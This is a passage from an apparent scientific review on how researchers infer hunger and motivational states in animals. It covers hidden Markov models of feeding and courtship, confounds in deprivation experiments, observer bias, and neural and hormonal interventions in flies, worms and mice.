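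McGrath and colleagues had records of only five to ten meals for some rats, so they estimated each rat's values together with those of its group. The model predicted how much individual rats ate across many conditions. It also predicted the next interval between meals better than an older measure, which compared the interval only with the size of the first meal and ignored food left over from earlier meals. But intervals varied widely at any given fullness. Like the caterpillars' nutrient level, fullness was calculated from the feeding record, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reflect the upper part of the intestine.

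They also gave rats four substances that reduce eating, and none reproduced the pattern of a full rat. Lithium chloride and a high dose of the gut hormone PYY₃₋₃₆ made rats end meals with less in their stomachs, as nausea might. Rats given leptin, a hormone that reflects the body's fat stores, tended to end meals regardless of how full they were. Judged by total food intake alone, all these rats would have looked less hungry, which is the mistake Miller warned against.

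### States that change how an animal responds

In the models so far, a state makes some behaviours more frequent, but it can also change how an animal responds to what it senses. Suppose a hungry fly goes to a particular spot 80% of the time when there is a smell of food there and 20% of the time when there isn't, while a sated fly goes there 20% of the time with the smell and 80% without it. If the fly is hungry half the time, it goes there 50% of the time with or without the smell, and an observer who averages over the states will conclude that the smell has no effect.

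To find hidden states, researchers combine a hidden Markov model with generalized linear models, equations that turn a weighted sum of stimuli into the probability of each response. Each state has its own weights. *Sex-specific behavioral feedback modulates sensorimotor processing and drives flexible social behavior* describes one such model of courtship in fruit flies. It predicts a male's song from ten measures of his and the female's movements and positions over the previous four seconds.

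Neuroscientists had earlier fitted a similar model to 2,765 minutes of courtship by 276 pairs of flies. A male can sing a humming "sine" song or one of two pulsed songs, or stay silent. The researchers used 17 cues, such as his speed and his distance from the female, to predict which of these he would do. They chose a model with three states. In the "close" state he was usually near the female and moving slowly towards her, and in the "chasing" state he was moving towards her faster. In the "whatever" state he was usually farther away and facing elsewhere.

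Males produced all three songs, and silence, in every state, but the effect of the cues changed between states. A faster male was more likely to sing a pulsed song than a sine song in the close state but less likely to in the chasing state, a reversal that averaging over the states had hidden.

The researchers measured how much better each model predicted the song than chance, meaning a guess based only on how common each song was. A model with a single set of weights captured 14.6% of the information left to explain, and a model with three states captured 84.6%. But an ordinary hidden Markov model that ignored the cues did nearly as well, because songs last for a while, so it could predict that the male would continue what he was doing. Predicting the song at the moments when he changed it was a harder test. At those moments, the three-state model did 1.02 bits per change better than chance,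 while the ordinary model did 2.7 bits worse than chance. A model of hunger might similarly predict almost every minute of a long meal without being able to predict when the meal will end.

*State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* (2025) extends these models to worms crawling towards a higher concentration of a chemical. A model with two states, in which switching depends on what the worm senses, described the worms' movements better than the alternatives. A computer search for the best way to reach higher concentrations, limited only by general statistics of how worms move, also produced a strategy with two states. This suggests that switching is useful to a worm, although it doesn't show that the states are motivational.

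Priestley, Chiew and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, looked specifically for motivation. Four rhesus monkeys saw a series of opportunities that differed in the size and probability of the reward. A monkey could pursue each one, which took a little time, or let it pass. Some periods were rich in good opportunities and others were poor. The chance of pursuing an opportunity followed

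logit P(pursue) = *b* + *w* × (expected value) + (effects of other cues)

where *b* could differ between hidden states and everything else stayed the same. The hidden state was therefore a general readiness to pursue rewards, after allowing for what was on offer.

Two states best described each monkey's behaviour. The monkeys were more often in the high state when recent opportunities had been good. Further analyses showed that tiredness, satiety and time on the task could not fully account for the states. If these results are right, the monkeys had a changeable condition that directed them towards rewards and was not simply hunger.

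### How many states?

To decide how many states to include, researchers can use a score such as BIC, which penalises a model for each quantity it has to estimate. The lever-pressing model requires 8 quantities with two states, 16 with three and 26 with four, so each added state must improve the fit enough to outweigh a larger penalty. Researchers can also use cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* describes doing this with mice, holding out about a fifth of the sessions at a time. For the singing flies, a model with four states predicted new songs about as well as one with three, and the males rarely entered the fourth state, so the researchers kept three.

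Methods for inferring hidden states favour models that predict behaviour well, and the model that predicts best may have more states than the animal does. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) uses simulations to show that standard scores for comparing models tend to favour too many states when researchers want each state to be meaningful.

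An extra state can compensate for a false assumption elsewhere in the model. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state is the same every minute. If a hungry animal has a 0.1 chance of becoming sated each minute, its hungry spells last 10 minutes on average, but the most common length is one minute. If real spells rarely end so soon, a modeller can reproduce this with two "hungry" states in a row, both with the same chance of feeding and each with a 0.2 chance of ending in any minute. The average spell still lasts 10 minutes, but no spell lasts only one, and the most common lengths are five and six. The second state makes the model fit better, although the animal has only one kind of hunger.

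The caterpillar data could easily have misled someone into adding a second hungry state. In simulations from the model fitted to the first caterpillar, hungry spells lasted 7.9 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. One ordinary hungry state with that average would give a standard deviation of 7.4, while two in a row would give 4.8, which is much closer to 5.1. Zucchini and his colleagues didn't need the second state because the nutrient level in their model already made long spells more likely to end. A model may also gain an extra state, entered only by the fastest feeders, if researchers pool animals that feed at different rates when hungry.

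More data won't fix this and may make it worse. Suppose an unnecessary state adds five parameters and raises the log probability of each observation by 0.01 on average. With 1,000 observations the total gain is 10, less than BIC's penalty of about 17 on the same scale. With 10,000 observations the gain is 100, but the penalty is only about 23. Cross-validation has the same weakness, since the new records will also contain few one-minute spells.

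Pohle and colleagues offer a step-by-step procedure for choosing the number of states and illustrate it with muskox movements. McClintock and colleagues think that no automatic method exists and that the choice usually has to rely on expert knowledge of the animal. It also makes sense to check whether changing an assumption, such as one about how long states last, makes an extra state unnecessary.

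### Are the states separate at all?

A model with two states will find two states even in an animal whose condition changes smoothly. Eldar and colleagues tested this by simulating 20 sets of data in which the rate of pressing rose gradually after each reward. They based ten sets on the real rats found to have two states and ten on those found to have three. Their method found two states in 19 of the sets and three in the other. Gradual change is therefore unlikely to explain why many real rats were found to have three states, but a finding of two states is no evidence of an abrupt switch.

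The monkeys' choices changed abruptly at the switches inferred with the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method places switches where the choices change. Even in a record of coin tosses, one could pick out stretches with many heads and find an abrupt change at their edges.

Finding the same states with a different model is only partial evidence that the states exist. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* compares two hidden-state models of decisions by rats, one of which represents each decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. The states from the two models matched better than chance in every rat. But both models assume separate states, so their agreement can't show that this assumption is right.

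*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes training recurrent neural networks, whose activity at each moment feeds into the next, to imitate hidden Markov models. The networks' activity varies continuously, yet they accurately reproduced how often the hidden Markov models produced each output and how those models moved between states. An animal's nervous system could also produce such behaviour through continuously varying activity, so a hidden Markov model's good fit to the behaviour does not establish that the animal has separate internal states.

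Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a stricter test of a model. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026), a review of how organisms come to ignore a repeated stimulus, compares two models of fruit flies. One is a hidden Markov model, whose states and switching rates summarise the observed behaviour. The other describes a continuous internal process. Once researchers have estimated its parameters, they can use it to predict how flies will respond to a new schedule of stimuli without refitting it. Researchers could test a model of hunger in a similar way by fitting it to animals with constant access to food, then using it to predict their first meal after a missed one.

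### What gives a state its name?

The calculations for the hungry animal did not depend on the word "hungry". If we swap the names of the two states and keep the numbers, the model gives each possible record the same probability as before. Zucchini and MacDonald call the names "hungry" and "sated" an artefact of their model. They suggest that we could instead define the first state as the one in which the chance of feeding is, say, 0.9.

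The name given to a hidden state can be misleading. In one study of seven caterpillars, the model put all of them in the "sated" state at the start. But they had just moulted, and an insect can't use its mouthparts until its new skin has hardened, so they may have been badly short of food but unable to eat. The model could not distinguish a caterpillar that had eaten enough from one that couldn't eat, because both leave a record of not feeding.

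Models of tracked animals' movements often find a state in which an animal takes short steps and turns a lot, which researchers often call "foraging". McClintock and colleagues warn that location data alone usually can't show when an animal was actually foraging. They recommend adding other information, such as stomach temperature for seals and other marine mammals. Models that assign goals to an animal instead of states have a related problem, since different goals can account for the same behaviour.

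Researchers can also define a state before fitting the model. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) assumes that people alternate between an "engaged" strategy, in which they use what they have learned about rewards, and a "lapsed" one, in which they don't. This definition specifies how a lapse affects a person's choices but does not explain why it happened. The paper mentions mood, emotions and possibly depression as influences on engagement.

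Priestley and colleagues checked the monkeys' inferred states against measurements they had not given to the model. In the high state, the monkeys' pupils were wider and they were quicker to start pursuing a reward. They also pursued more rewards, but this adds no evidence because the model defined the state that way. The pupil sizes and reaction times are better evidence that the state was more than a pattern in the choices. They are consistent with calling the state "motivation", but wide pupils are a general sign of arousal, so they can't show what the monkeys were motivated to get.

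When researchers used light to activate a particular pair of neurons in the singing flies, males became much more likely to enter the close state, so named because males in it are usually near the female. Males in this state normally sing mostly sine song. During the activation they mostly sang pulsed songs, but their choice of song depended on the cues in the way typical of the close state. This happened even when the male was far from the female.

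## Which other explanations must be ruled out before hunger is inferred?

If one group of rats eats more than another, an experimenter might conclude that it is hungrier. The number of other plausible explanations depends on how the groups came to differ. If the experimenter assigned the rats at random and withheld food from one group, lasting differences in size or temperament probably don't explain the gap. Those and many other differences could explain it if the experimenter just compared two existing cages in the same room.

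Most rival explanations predict something that hunger doesn't. In the table below, group A has eaten more than group B.

| Explanation | Why A might eat more | What we should then expect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory adaptation | B has smelled or tasted this food so often that it responds less | B eats as much as A when the food has a new flavour | Give both groups equal exposure to the food, then try an unfamiliar flavour |
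| Fatigue or weakness | B is too tired or weak to eat much | B also walks and climbs less, and soft food within reach closes the gap | Offer food that takes no effort, and measure an unrelated activity |
| Body size and metabolic rate | A's animals are larger or use energy faster | The gap remains after both groups have had unlimited food for days | Assign animals at random and compare those of equal starting weight, or test each animal both fed and fasted |
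| Learning about the food | A has learned that the food is good, or that it will soon disappear | A loses its lead when the food and feeding routine are new to both groups | Give both groups the same feeding history |
| Time of day | The test falls at A's usual feeding hour | Eating follows the clock, however long ago the last meal was | Test both groups at the same hour of their daily cycle, and vary when the fast begins |
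| Temperature | A is warmer, so it eats and digests faster | The gap disappears when both groups are equally warm | Hold the temperature constant |
| General arousal or stress | Something has excited or alarmed A | A also responds more to water, mates and noises | Accustom the animals to handling, and test responses unrelated to food |
| Illness | B is ill, and eating makes it feel worse | B shows other signs of illness and eats little even after a fast | Check the animals' health before the test |
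| Other animals | A's neighbours prompt it to eat or compete with it for food | The gap disappears when each animal eats alone | Test animals both alone and in groups |
| Observer expectation | The observer expects A to eat more and counts doubtful cases that way | The gap shrinks when the scorer doesn't know which group is which | Use blind or automated scoring |

Several of these factors can affect a single measure. Bernays and Chapman (1972), in *Meal size in nymphs of Locusta migratoria*, weighed the guts of young locusts immediately after a meal. The locusts ate larger meals after longer periods without food, as expected if hunger increases meal size. But females ate more than males under the same conditions, and meal size varied with the type of food and the locusts' previous conditioning.

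Sensory adaptation and learning can also predict similar results, since a new food could close the gap between groups A and B in either case. If B had become used to the old food, B should eat more of the new one, whereas if A had learned to like the old food, A should eat less of the new one. The experimenter therefore needs to look at how much each group eats as well as the difference between them. Adaptation is a realistic worry even in flies. *Dopamine modulation of sensory processing and adaptive behavior in flies* (Siju, De Backer and Grunwald Kadow, 2021) describes nerve cells that respond to a new odour but soon stop as it becomes familiar.

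### Thirsty rats that are also hungry

Random assignment doesn't ensure that a treatment changes only hunger. In *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, William Verplanck and John Hayes gave 12 rats food and water, only food, only water, or neither for 21 hours. They then kept both from the rats for half an hour before measuring what each rat ate and drank in one hour. Every rat went through all the treatments in a random order, so lasting differences between rats could not explain the results.

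During the 21 hours, rats without water ate an average of 11.1 grams of dry food, compared with 19.7 grams when they had both food and water. Rats without food drank 12.9 grams of water instead of 31.3. Withholding water therefore also left the rats short of food, even though food was available the whole time.

How much the rats ate in the test hour depended heavily on whether they had water during it.

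| What the rats had for 21 hours | Food eaten in the test hour without water | Food eaten in the test hour with water |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water | 2.52 g | 3.60 g |
| Food only | 1.11 g | 5.55 g |
| Water only | 7.02 g | 8.68 g |
| Neither | 6.03 g | 8.97 g |

Verplanck and Hayes found that when rats were tested without water, going without water for a day reduced their eating by more than half, from 2.52 grams to 1.11. When water was available during the test, the same treatment increased eating by more than half, from 3.60 grams to 5.55. Testing only without water would have missed this increase. The rats had probably become hungry, but thirst kept them from eating dry food when they had nothing to drink.

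A second experiment supports this explanation. After 21 hours with food but no water, some rats were given water but no food for an hour, while others were given neither. Both groups then had food but no water for an hour. The group that had been given water ate 6.02 grams, and the other group ate 1.61 grams. Each group contained only three rats.

Verplanck and Hayes wrote, "speaking loosely", that thirsty rats are hungry rats and vice versa. Their evidence that hungry rats are thirsty is weaker. Rats that had gone without food drank only 1.08 grams of water when offered water alone, but 7.26 grams when offered food as well. Eating could explain all of the extra drinking, without any earlier thirst, because dry food makes rats thirsty and these rats ate a lot of it. They drank about 0.8 grams of water per gram of food, compared with 1.3 grams for rats that had not been deprived of food or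 water. Drinking water doesn't create a need for food in the same way, so the case for hidden hunger in thirsty rats is better.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a group with unlimited water but only 11.1 grams of food, the amount that thirsty rats chose to eat. If this group later ate as much as the thirsty rats did once they had water, the earlier drop in food intake would be enough to explain how much the thirsty rats ate. Any difference between the groups would have to come from the lack of water.

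The problem affected other research too. Psychologists of the time often assumed that a rat without food was hungry but not thirsty, and used such rats to study whether animals learn where water is when they don't need it. Verplanck and Hayes suggested that the overlap between the two kinds of deprivation might explain those studies' inconsistent results.

### Locusts that choose their temperature

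A shortage of food can also affect eating indirectly, by changing something else the animal does. Locusts warm up or cool down by moving to warmer or cooler places, and their temperature affects how much they eat and which nutrients they absorb. *Insect herbivores can choose microclimates* reports that young migratory locusts fed kangaroo grass absorbed 1.5 grams of carbohydrate per gram of protein at 32°C, but only 1.1 grams at 38°C. A locust eating this grass should therefore prefer 38°C if it is short of protein and 32°C if it is short of carbohydrate.

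The experimenters fed some locusts a low-protein food for four hours and others a low-carbohydrate food. Each locust then ate a meal of grass on a steel plate that was about 27°C at one end and 45°C at the other. After kangaroo grass, the locusts short of protein settled at 38.3°C on average, and those short of carbohydrate settled at 34.1°C. After wheat, both groups chose about 37.8°C. The experimenters had predicted this, because locusts absorb more of both nutrients from wheat when they are warm. The wheat result also makes it unlikely that a lack of carbohydrate had left the locusts too weak to reach the warm end.

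Suppose both groups eat kangaroo grass in an enclosure with warm and cool spots. Locusts ate this grass 38% faster at 38°C than at 32°C. If the rate rises steadily between those temperatures, the locusts short of protein would eat about a quarter more than the others because they were warmer, even if both groups were equally eager to eat.

Keeping all the locusts at one temperature would remove this difference, and an experimenter should do so to find out whether the protein shortage makes locusts more eager to eat. To measure the shortage's total effect on eating, the experimenter should let the locusts move, because the shortage caused them to seek warmth, and the warmth is part of how it affects eating. The warmth would be a confound if it came from something unrelated to the shortage, such as a heater that happened to be near one cage.

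The choice of temperature is good evidence of a changeable condition that directs a locust towards what it lacks, but locusts with the same shortage can also behave differently because of what they have learned. In another experiment, some locusts first spent three days eating kangaroo grass while the experimenters moved them between 32°C and 38°C. When these locusts were later short of carbohydrate, more than 85% chose the zone around 32°C, compared with fewer than half of the inexperienced ones.

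A preference for warmth also has causes unrelated to food. *Behavioral thermoregulation in Locusta migratoria manilensis* reports that locusts infected with a fungus kept themselves 1–3°C warmer than healthy ones.

### Locusts on the march

Young locusts, which cannot fly, march in large bands, possibly because each locust is hungry and looking for food. *Locust Collective Motion and Its Modeling* notes that research has firmly established that nutrition affects how much, how fast and how far locusts march, although the entomologist Boris Uvarov had earlier rejected any connection between marching and hunger.

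*Nutritional state and collective motion* (Bazazi, Romanczuk and colleagues, 2011) compared locusts on different diets, both alone and in groups. Diet had only a minor effect on how isolated locusts moved, but groups on different diets moved very differently. The researchers attribute the group differences to diet's effect on encounters between locusts, and think that cannibalism may drive locusts to march. Locusts are a source of protein for one another, so one that stops may be eaten. In an earlier experiment, described in National Geographic's *March of the locusts*, Bazazi found that locusts were much more likely to start moving when others approached from behind.

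If this explanation is right, a locust's marching is partly evidence of its neighbours' hunger. An experimenter could test this by putting one well-fed locust among nine that lack protein. The well-fed locust should march about as much as its neighbours if encounters matter most, and less if its own hunger matters most.

There is probably some direct effect too. *Plasticity of collective behavior in a nomadic early spring folivore* cites research in which locusts moved more as the amino acids in their blood fell. Researchers are also still studying how neighbours influence a marching locust. According to the American Physical Society (2025), blinded locusts kept bumping into their neighbours, but most collisions did not affect which way they went. This is compatible with Bazazi's account, since a threat from behind could start a locust moving without determining its direction.

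Time of day can produce a similar mistake. *Agent-based and continuous models of hopper bands for the Australian plague locust* notes that bands march in one or two periods a day, for up to nine hours in total, and rest the remainder of the time. An observer who filmed one band marching and another resting would find a large difference in activity even if both were equally well fed.

### Observers who expect hunger

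In *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024) tested whether expecting animals to be hungry affects how people record their behaviour. The day before a class, they emailed students about a video of roughly 200 pigeons, telling a random half that the pigeons were near starvation and the other half that they were overfed. Every student then watched the same 62-second video, estimated the percentage of the flock that was feeding, and counted the pecks of two pigeons of their choice. Afterwards, the students reported whether they had expected hungry or sated pigeons.

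The researchers analysed the answers of 81 students. Expectation had no clear effect on the estimated percentage of pigeons feeding. But students who said they had expected hungry pigeons counted 11.4 pecks a minute, about 4.1 more than those who said they had expected sated ones (95% interval 0.9 to 8.0).

Keaney and his co-authors concluded that expectation had biased the counts. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because 24 of the 81 students reported the opposite expectation to the one their email implied. When the researchers compared students by the email they had received, the difference was only 1.6 pecks a minute, with an interval from −2.0 to 5.4. Only this comparison was between randomly assigned groups. The students reported their expectations after counting, so some who had watched a busy pigeon may have decided that they had expected it to be hungry. The researchers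 suspect that many students hadn't read the email, which could have hidden a real effect. They recommend that future versions ask about expectations before the video.

The experiment provides better evidence of bias in which pigeons the students watched. Of 35 pigeons that the researchers picked at random, 34% never fed during the video, but only 10% of the students' observations were of pigeons that never fed. The random sample averaged about 1.3 pecks a minute. Avoiding some of the pigeons that never fed would alone have raised the students' average to only about 1.8, so they must also have chosen unusually busy feeders or counted too many pecks. The researchers had thought that counting pecks would be fairly objective, but they had let the students choose which pigeons to watch.

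Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) ran a cleaner test in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*. They showed veterinary students the same recordings twice, slightly altered so that the students wouldn't recognise them, and gave false information with one showing. Students scored cattle as panting more when told that the air was 5°C warmer than it had been. They also saw more positive emotions in hens when told that the hens came from an organic farm. Differences between students or between animals cannot explain these results, because each student scored identical behaviour both times.

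Expectation does not always have such an effect. *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings* describes a similar test in which false information about how long a fish had been out of water did not bias scores of its reflexes. In *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, van Wilgenburg and Elgar suggest that bias is more likely when a behaviour is poorly defined, hard to see or a matter of judgement. Judging whether a fly briefly touched a sugar drop is therefore more prone to bias than weighing the food left in a bowl.

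The usual remedy is blind scoring, in which a colleague replaces the group names on the recordings with codes and reveals them only after the scorer has finished. The scorer should not choose which animals to score, since the pigeon experiment shows how much that choice can matter. Blinding may be imperfect if fasted animals look thin. A second, blinded scorer can provide a further check. *Influences of Double Versus Snaffle Bridles on Equine Behaviour at Dressage Competitions* reports that a second scorer gave horses different scores from the first, but that the disagreement was similar for both kinds of bridle. The first scorer was therefore unlikely to have favoured one bridle.

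Blind scoring has been rare. *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* reviewed several hundred articles published in five animal behaviour journals between 1970 and 2010, and fewer than 10% reported blind scoring or high agreement between independent scorers. Keaney and his co-authors cite a comparison in evolutionary biology in which experiments without blinding found effects 27% larger in the expected direction than blinded ones. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between the experiments, because researchers were not randomly assigned to work blind.

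Automated scoring applies one rule to every animal. Bazazi, for example, used software to track her locusts' speed and position. But people still choose the rule, and they can bias the results by adjusting it after seeing which version makes fasted animals look hungrier. Software can also make different errors in the two groups, for instance by losing track of thin animals more often.

Neither method helps if the observer's expectation changes what the animal does. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes experiments in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal told some students that their rats were "bright" and others that theirs were "dull". All the rats were drawn at random from the same colony, but those that students believed to be bright performed better. If the students handled these rats differently, the difference in performance may have been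 real, and a blind scorer would have found it too. The person who handles and feeds the animals therefore also needs to be unaware of which group each animal is in.

### Faults in the sample

Repeated records from one animal provide less evidence than the same number of records from different animals. In the second experiment by Verplanck and Hayes, each group had three rats tested on five days, which makes 15 records but still only three rats. If *n* animals provide *m* records each, and *r* is the repeatability of the behaviour, the records are worth about

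*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a repeatability of 0.5, the 15 records are worth only five. An experimenter who treated them as 15 would find a "significant" difference between two identical treatments about a quarter of the time instead of the intended 5%. Researchers call this mistake pseudoreplication. In their first experiment, Verplanck and Hayes avoided it by averaging each rat's five days into a single value.

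Animals in one cage share its temperature, its infections and one another's company. If an experimenter withholds food from one cage of ten rats and feeds another, a faulty heater in one cage could explain any difference in behaviour between them, and adding more rats to each cage wouldn't rule that out. Ten locusts marching together likewise count as one observation of a group, because each affects the others.

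An animal's behaviour can also determine whether it is included in a sample. In the temperature-choice study, the experimenters excluded about 10% of their locusts because they hadn't eaten within two hours. This exclusion matters little for studying where locusts go after a meal, but it could ruin a comparison of hunger. Suppose 90 of 100 fasted locusts and 40 of 100 fed ones eat, and each locust that eats takes 50 milligrams. The group averages are 45 and 20 milligrams, but if the experimenter drops the locusts that didn't eat, both averages become 50 and the effect of fasting disappears. Baited traps can similarly create a difference if only hungry animals enter them.

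Choosing labels after seeing the data can produce apparent hunger where there is none. Even if flies drink at random, an observer can call the ones that drink "hungry" and report that every hungry fly drank. Offering sugar again would expose the mistake, because the "hungry" flies would be no more likely to drink than the others. A less obvious version of the mistake is to measure ten behaviours and treat whichever one differs between the groups as the sign of hunger. If the behaviours are independent and the groups are really the same, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will differ at the 5% level. An experimenter can avoid this by writing down what will count as hunger before looking at the records, or by using one set of animals to choose the definition and another to test it.

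## What do experiments on feeding, hormones and neurons add?

The American entomologist Vincent Dethier spent much of his career studying the black blowfly, *Phormia regina*. A hungry blowfly extends its proboscis when sugar touches the taste hairs on its feet, and it stops eating once it has had enough. To find out what makes it stop, Dethier cut the recurrent nerve, which carries signals from the foregut to the brain. The fly began its next meal normally but did not stop eating. In his description from *To Know a Fly* (1962), quoted in Improbable Research's *The Over-Expansive Fly* (2004), the fly became so round and transparent that it could almost serve as a magnifying lens, and it was still trying to eat when its feet no longer reached the ground. *Regulation of Tarsal Taste Threshold* reports that flies with a cut nerve eat more than twice the normal amount.

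Dethier cut the nerve instead of waiting for the fly's internal signals to vary on their own. During an ordinary meal, the gut fills, sugar enters the blood and time passes, so we cannot tell from a record of meals which of these makes the fly stop. Cutting the nerve removes one signal without changing the food or the fly's history. If the fly then keeps eating, that signal probably helps to stop it during a normal meal.

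The same reasoning applies to hormones. Suppose a hormone rises during a fast, and animals with more of it eat more. The hormone may make them eat, or an empty gut may cause both the rise and the eating. Both explanations predict the same correlation. An experimenter can distinguish them by injecting the hormone into fed animals, which should eat if the hormone causes eating and ignore the food if the empty gut causes both.

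Surgery can change more than the experimenter intended, so it needs controls too. In *Abdominal sensory neurons providing negative feedback to the feeding behavior*, Gelperin cut the blowfly's middle abdominal nerve and the two pairs of nerves beside it. Only cutting the middle nerve increased feeding significantly. The wounds were similar, so general damage is a poor explanation for the increase. The middle nerve carries signals from receptors that fire as the crop, the fly's storage sac, stretches.

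### Is hunger more than the absence of fullness?

These results led Dethier to ask whether a fly's hunger is anything beyond the loss of inhibition from its gut. Suppose that the taste of sugar excites feeding with strength *E*, that signals from the gut inhibit it with strength *I*, and that the fly eats whenever

*E* − *I* > *θ*

where *θ* is a fixed threshold. After a meal *I* is high and the fly ignores the sugar. As the gut empties, *I* falls, until the same drop of sugar makes the fly eat again. Nothing has built up inside it. Most recordings from blowflies' taste hairs fit this account, because the hairs responded to sugar about equally whether or not the fly had recently eaten. The change therefore had to be further in.

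Dethier and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued in weekly seminars about whether motivation was a useful concept and whether insects had it. *Vincent Gaston Dethier* (Gelperin, Hildebrand and Eisner, 2006) reports that some of them thought only vertebrates had motivation, until Dethier's experiments clearly showed it in insects.

The formula is better understood as a proposal about what hunger in a fly consists of than as evidence that flies never get hungry. A low value of *I* is a changeable internal condition that alters how the fly responds to the same sugar. But the proposal is incomplete. Greenberg and Stoffolano, in *The Effect of Age and Diapause on the Long-Term Intake of Protein*, credit Dethier and two other researchers with demonstrating a specific hunger for protein in flies. A single inhibition that weakens as the crop empties would release eating in general,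 so it cannot explain why a fly eats more protein in particular.

The formula also doesn't explain what a starved fly does when there is no food to taste. Devineni and Scaplen (2022), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, report that starved fruit flies move more than fed flies and prefer temperatures 2–3°C cooler, which saves energy. One could add a separate brake for each of these behaviours, but if one shortage lifts all the brakes together, the result looks much like Miller's diagram for thirst.

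### Inducing, blocking and tracking a state

To show that a process in the body plays the role of hunger, researchers need three results, because each is easy to misread without the others. Switching the process on in a fed animal should produce the set of behaviours that hunger produces, blocking it in a fasted animal should remove them, and its level should normally follow the need for food.

Activating neurons can produce the movements of eating without hunger. Neuroscience News describes how Motojiro Yoshihara and his colleagues used warmth to activate selected neurons in fruit flies. One pair of neurons made a fly stop walking and perform all eight movements of a normal meal, with no food present. These neurons evidently control the movements of eating rather than hunger, since a hungry fly without food would be expected to look for some.

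Blocking a hormone or a group of neurons can reduce eating by making the animal weak or unable to taste, rather than less hungry. *Taotie neurons regulate appetite in Drosophila* reports an experiment that addresses this problem well. When researchers silenced a group of neurons in flies that had gone 24 hours without food, the flies ate much less, although their bodies remained short of nutrients. They still preferred the stronger of two sugar solutions, so they could taste the food and get to it.

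The method used to silence neurons can itself affect feeding. In *Neuromodulatory circuit effects on Drosophila feeding behaviour and metabolism*, the researchers warmed flies to 31°C to turn on a gene that silences neurons. Control flies without the complete silencing system drank 40% more after the same warming. Researchers who compared silenced flies with unwarmed ones could therefore have attributed an effect of the heat to the silencing. Silencing neurons that make dopamine made flies much worse at climbing but hardly changed how much they ate.

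Reports of such experiments sometimes overstate what the behaviour shows. A peptide called dNPF promotes food-seeking in hungry flies. When researchers blocked its effect on neurons that communicate with the fly's memory centre, the flies stopped behaving as if they were hungry. This is evidence about the peptide's function, not about what flies think, but Scientific American wrote that the intervention could "trick them into thinking they were full".

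A small group of fruit fly neurons called IN1 comes closer to meeting all three requirements. HHMI, the medical research institute that employs the study's leader, Leslie Vosshall, reports that activating these neurons made fed flies eat and that silencing them stopped starved flies from eating. Their activity also fell as flies became full. But this evidence concerns how much a fly swallows once it has found food. Hunger also makes flies search for food, and IN1 neurons may not control that search.

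### Hunger on demand in mice

In mammals, the best-known candidates are the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, named after a peptide they make. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) made these neurons light-sensitive and shone light on them in well-fed mice. Activating only about 800 neurons made a mouse eat voraciously within minutes. Mice ate more when the light activated more neurons or flashed more often.

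Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, activated the same neurons with a drug. The mice ate more, searched intensely for food and were more motivated to work for it. They also used less energy and eventually gained fat. These effects disappeared when the activation stopped, and inhibiting the neurons in hungry mice reduced eating. The activated mice both ate more and worked harder for food, unlike Miller's rats with brain damage, which ate more but worked less. This makes it much more plausible that the neurons act on something close to hunger.

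The tracking requirement is harder to satisfy. AgRP neurons are more active in a fasted mouse, but Chen, Lin and colleagues found in 2015 that the activity drops as soon as the mouse detects food, before it has swallowed anything. A researcher who inferred hunger from the activity of these neurons would conclude that the mouse had lost its appetite just as it began to eat. In 2016 the same laboratory activated the neurons briefly before food arrived, then stopped, and the mice still ate intensively for tens of minutes. So the neurons seem to start a process that outlasts their activity, and whatever sustains the eating must be at least partly outside these neurons.

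Researchers have also begun to use interventions to test states they first inferred with statistical models. Priestley and colleagues studied monkeys that alternated between high and low readiness to pursue rewards. They recorded from the dorsal raphe nucleus, a source of serotonin in the brainstem, and found distinctive activity when the monkeys switched states. Disrupting this region made the monkeys less sensitive to how plentiful rewards were and disturbed the switching. This is good evidence that the inferred states correspond to something in the brain, but it is still unclear whether the region controls motivation itself or supplies the estimate of recent rewards on which motivation depends.

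### Missing the meal or missing the smell

An animal without food lacks both nutrients and the smell and taste of food, and an experiment on the worm *C. elegans* separated the effects of the two. In *Diverse states and stimuli tune olfactory receptor expression levels*, McLachlan, Kramer and colleagues (2022) took adult worms off the bacteria they eat for three hours and measured which genes their neurons were using to make proteins. The output of 802 genes had risen more than fourfold. About 17% of these (133) were genes for chemical receptors, including those used for smell, while such genes make up about 8.5% of the whole genome.

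Expression of one of these genes, *str-44*, rose about fivefold in a pair of neurons that attract worms to odours. The receptor it encodes detects two chemicals that probably signal food. To find out why expression rose, the researchers gave some worms bacteria that an antibiotic had made too large to swallow. For other worms, they put food out of reach on the lid of the dish. In both groups, expression was between the levels in fed and fasted worms. The smell of food therefore lowered expression somewhat, and eating lowered it further. When the researchers made the neurons produce a lot of *str-44*, the worms' foraging became more like that of starved worms.

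The level of *str-44* is still a poor measure of how much food a worm needs. Mild stress on the worm's water balance, from slightly saltier conditions or their equivalent, lowered *str-44* in fasted worms even though they had missed as much food as unstressed worms.

Boor, Meisel and Kim (2024), in *Neuroendocrine gene expression coupling of interoceptive bacterial food cues to foraging behavior*, studied another candidate in the same species. The gene *daf-7* encodes a hormone-like signal. Worms that lacked it in one pair of sensory neurons, called ASJ, spent less time roaming. In worms that lacked it everywhere, restoring it in those neurons partly restored the roaming. So the signal helps produce roaming, which is typical of worms on poor food. But *daf-7* responds to the absence of food quite differently from *str-44*.

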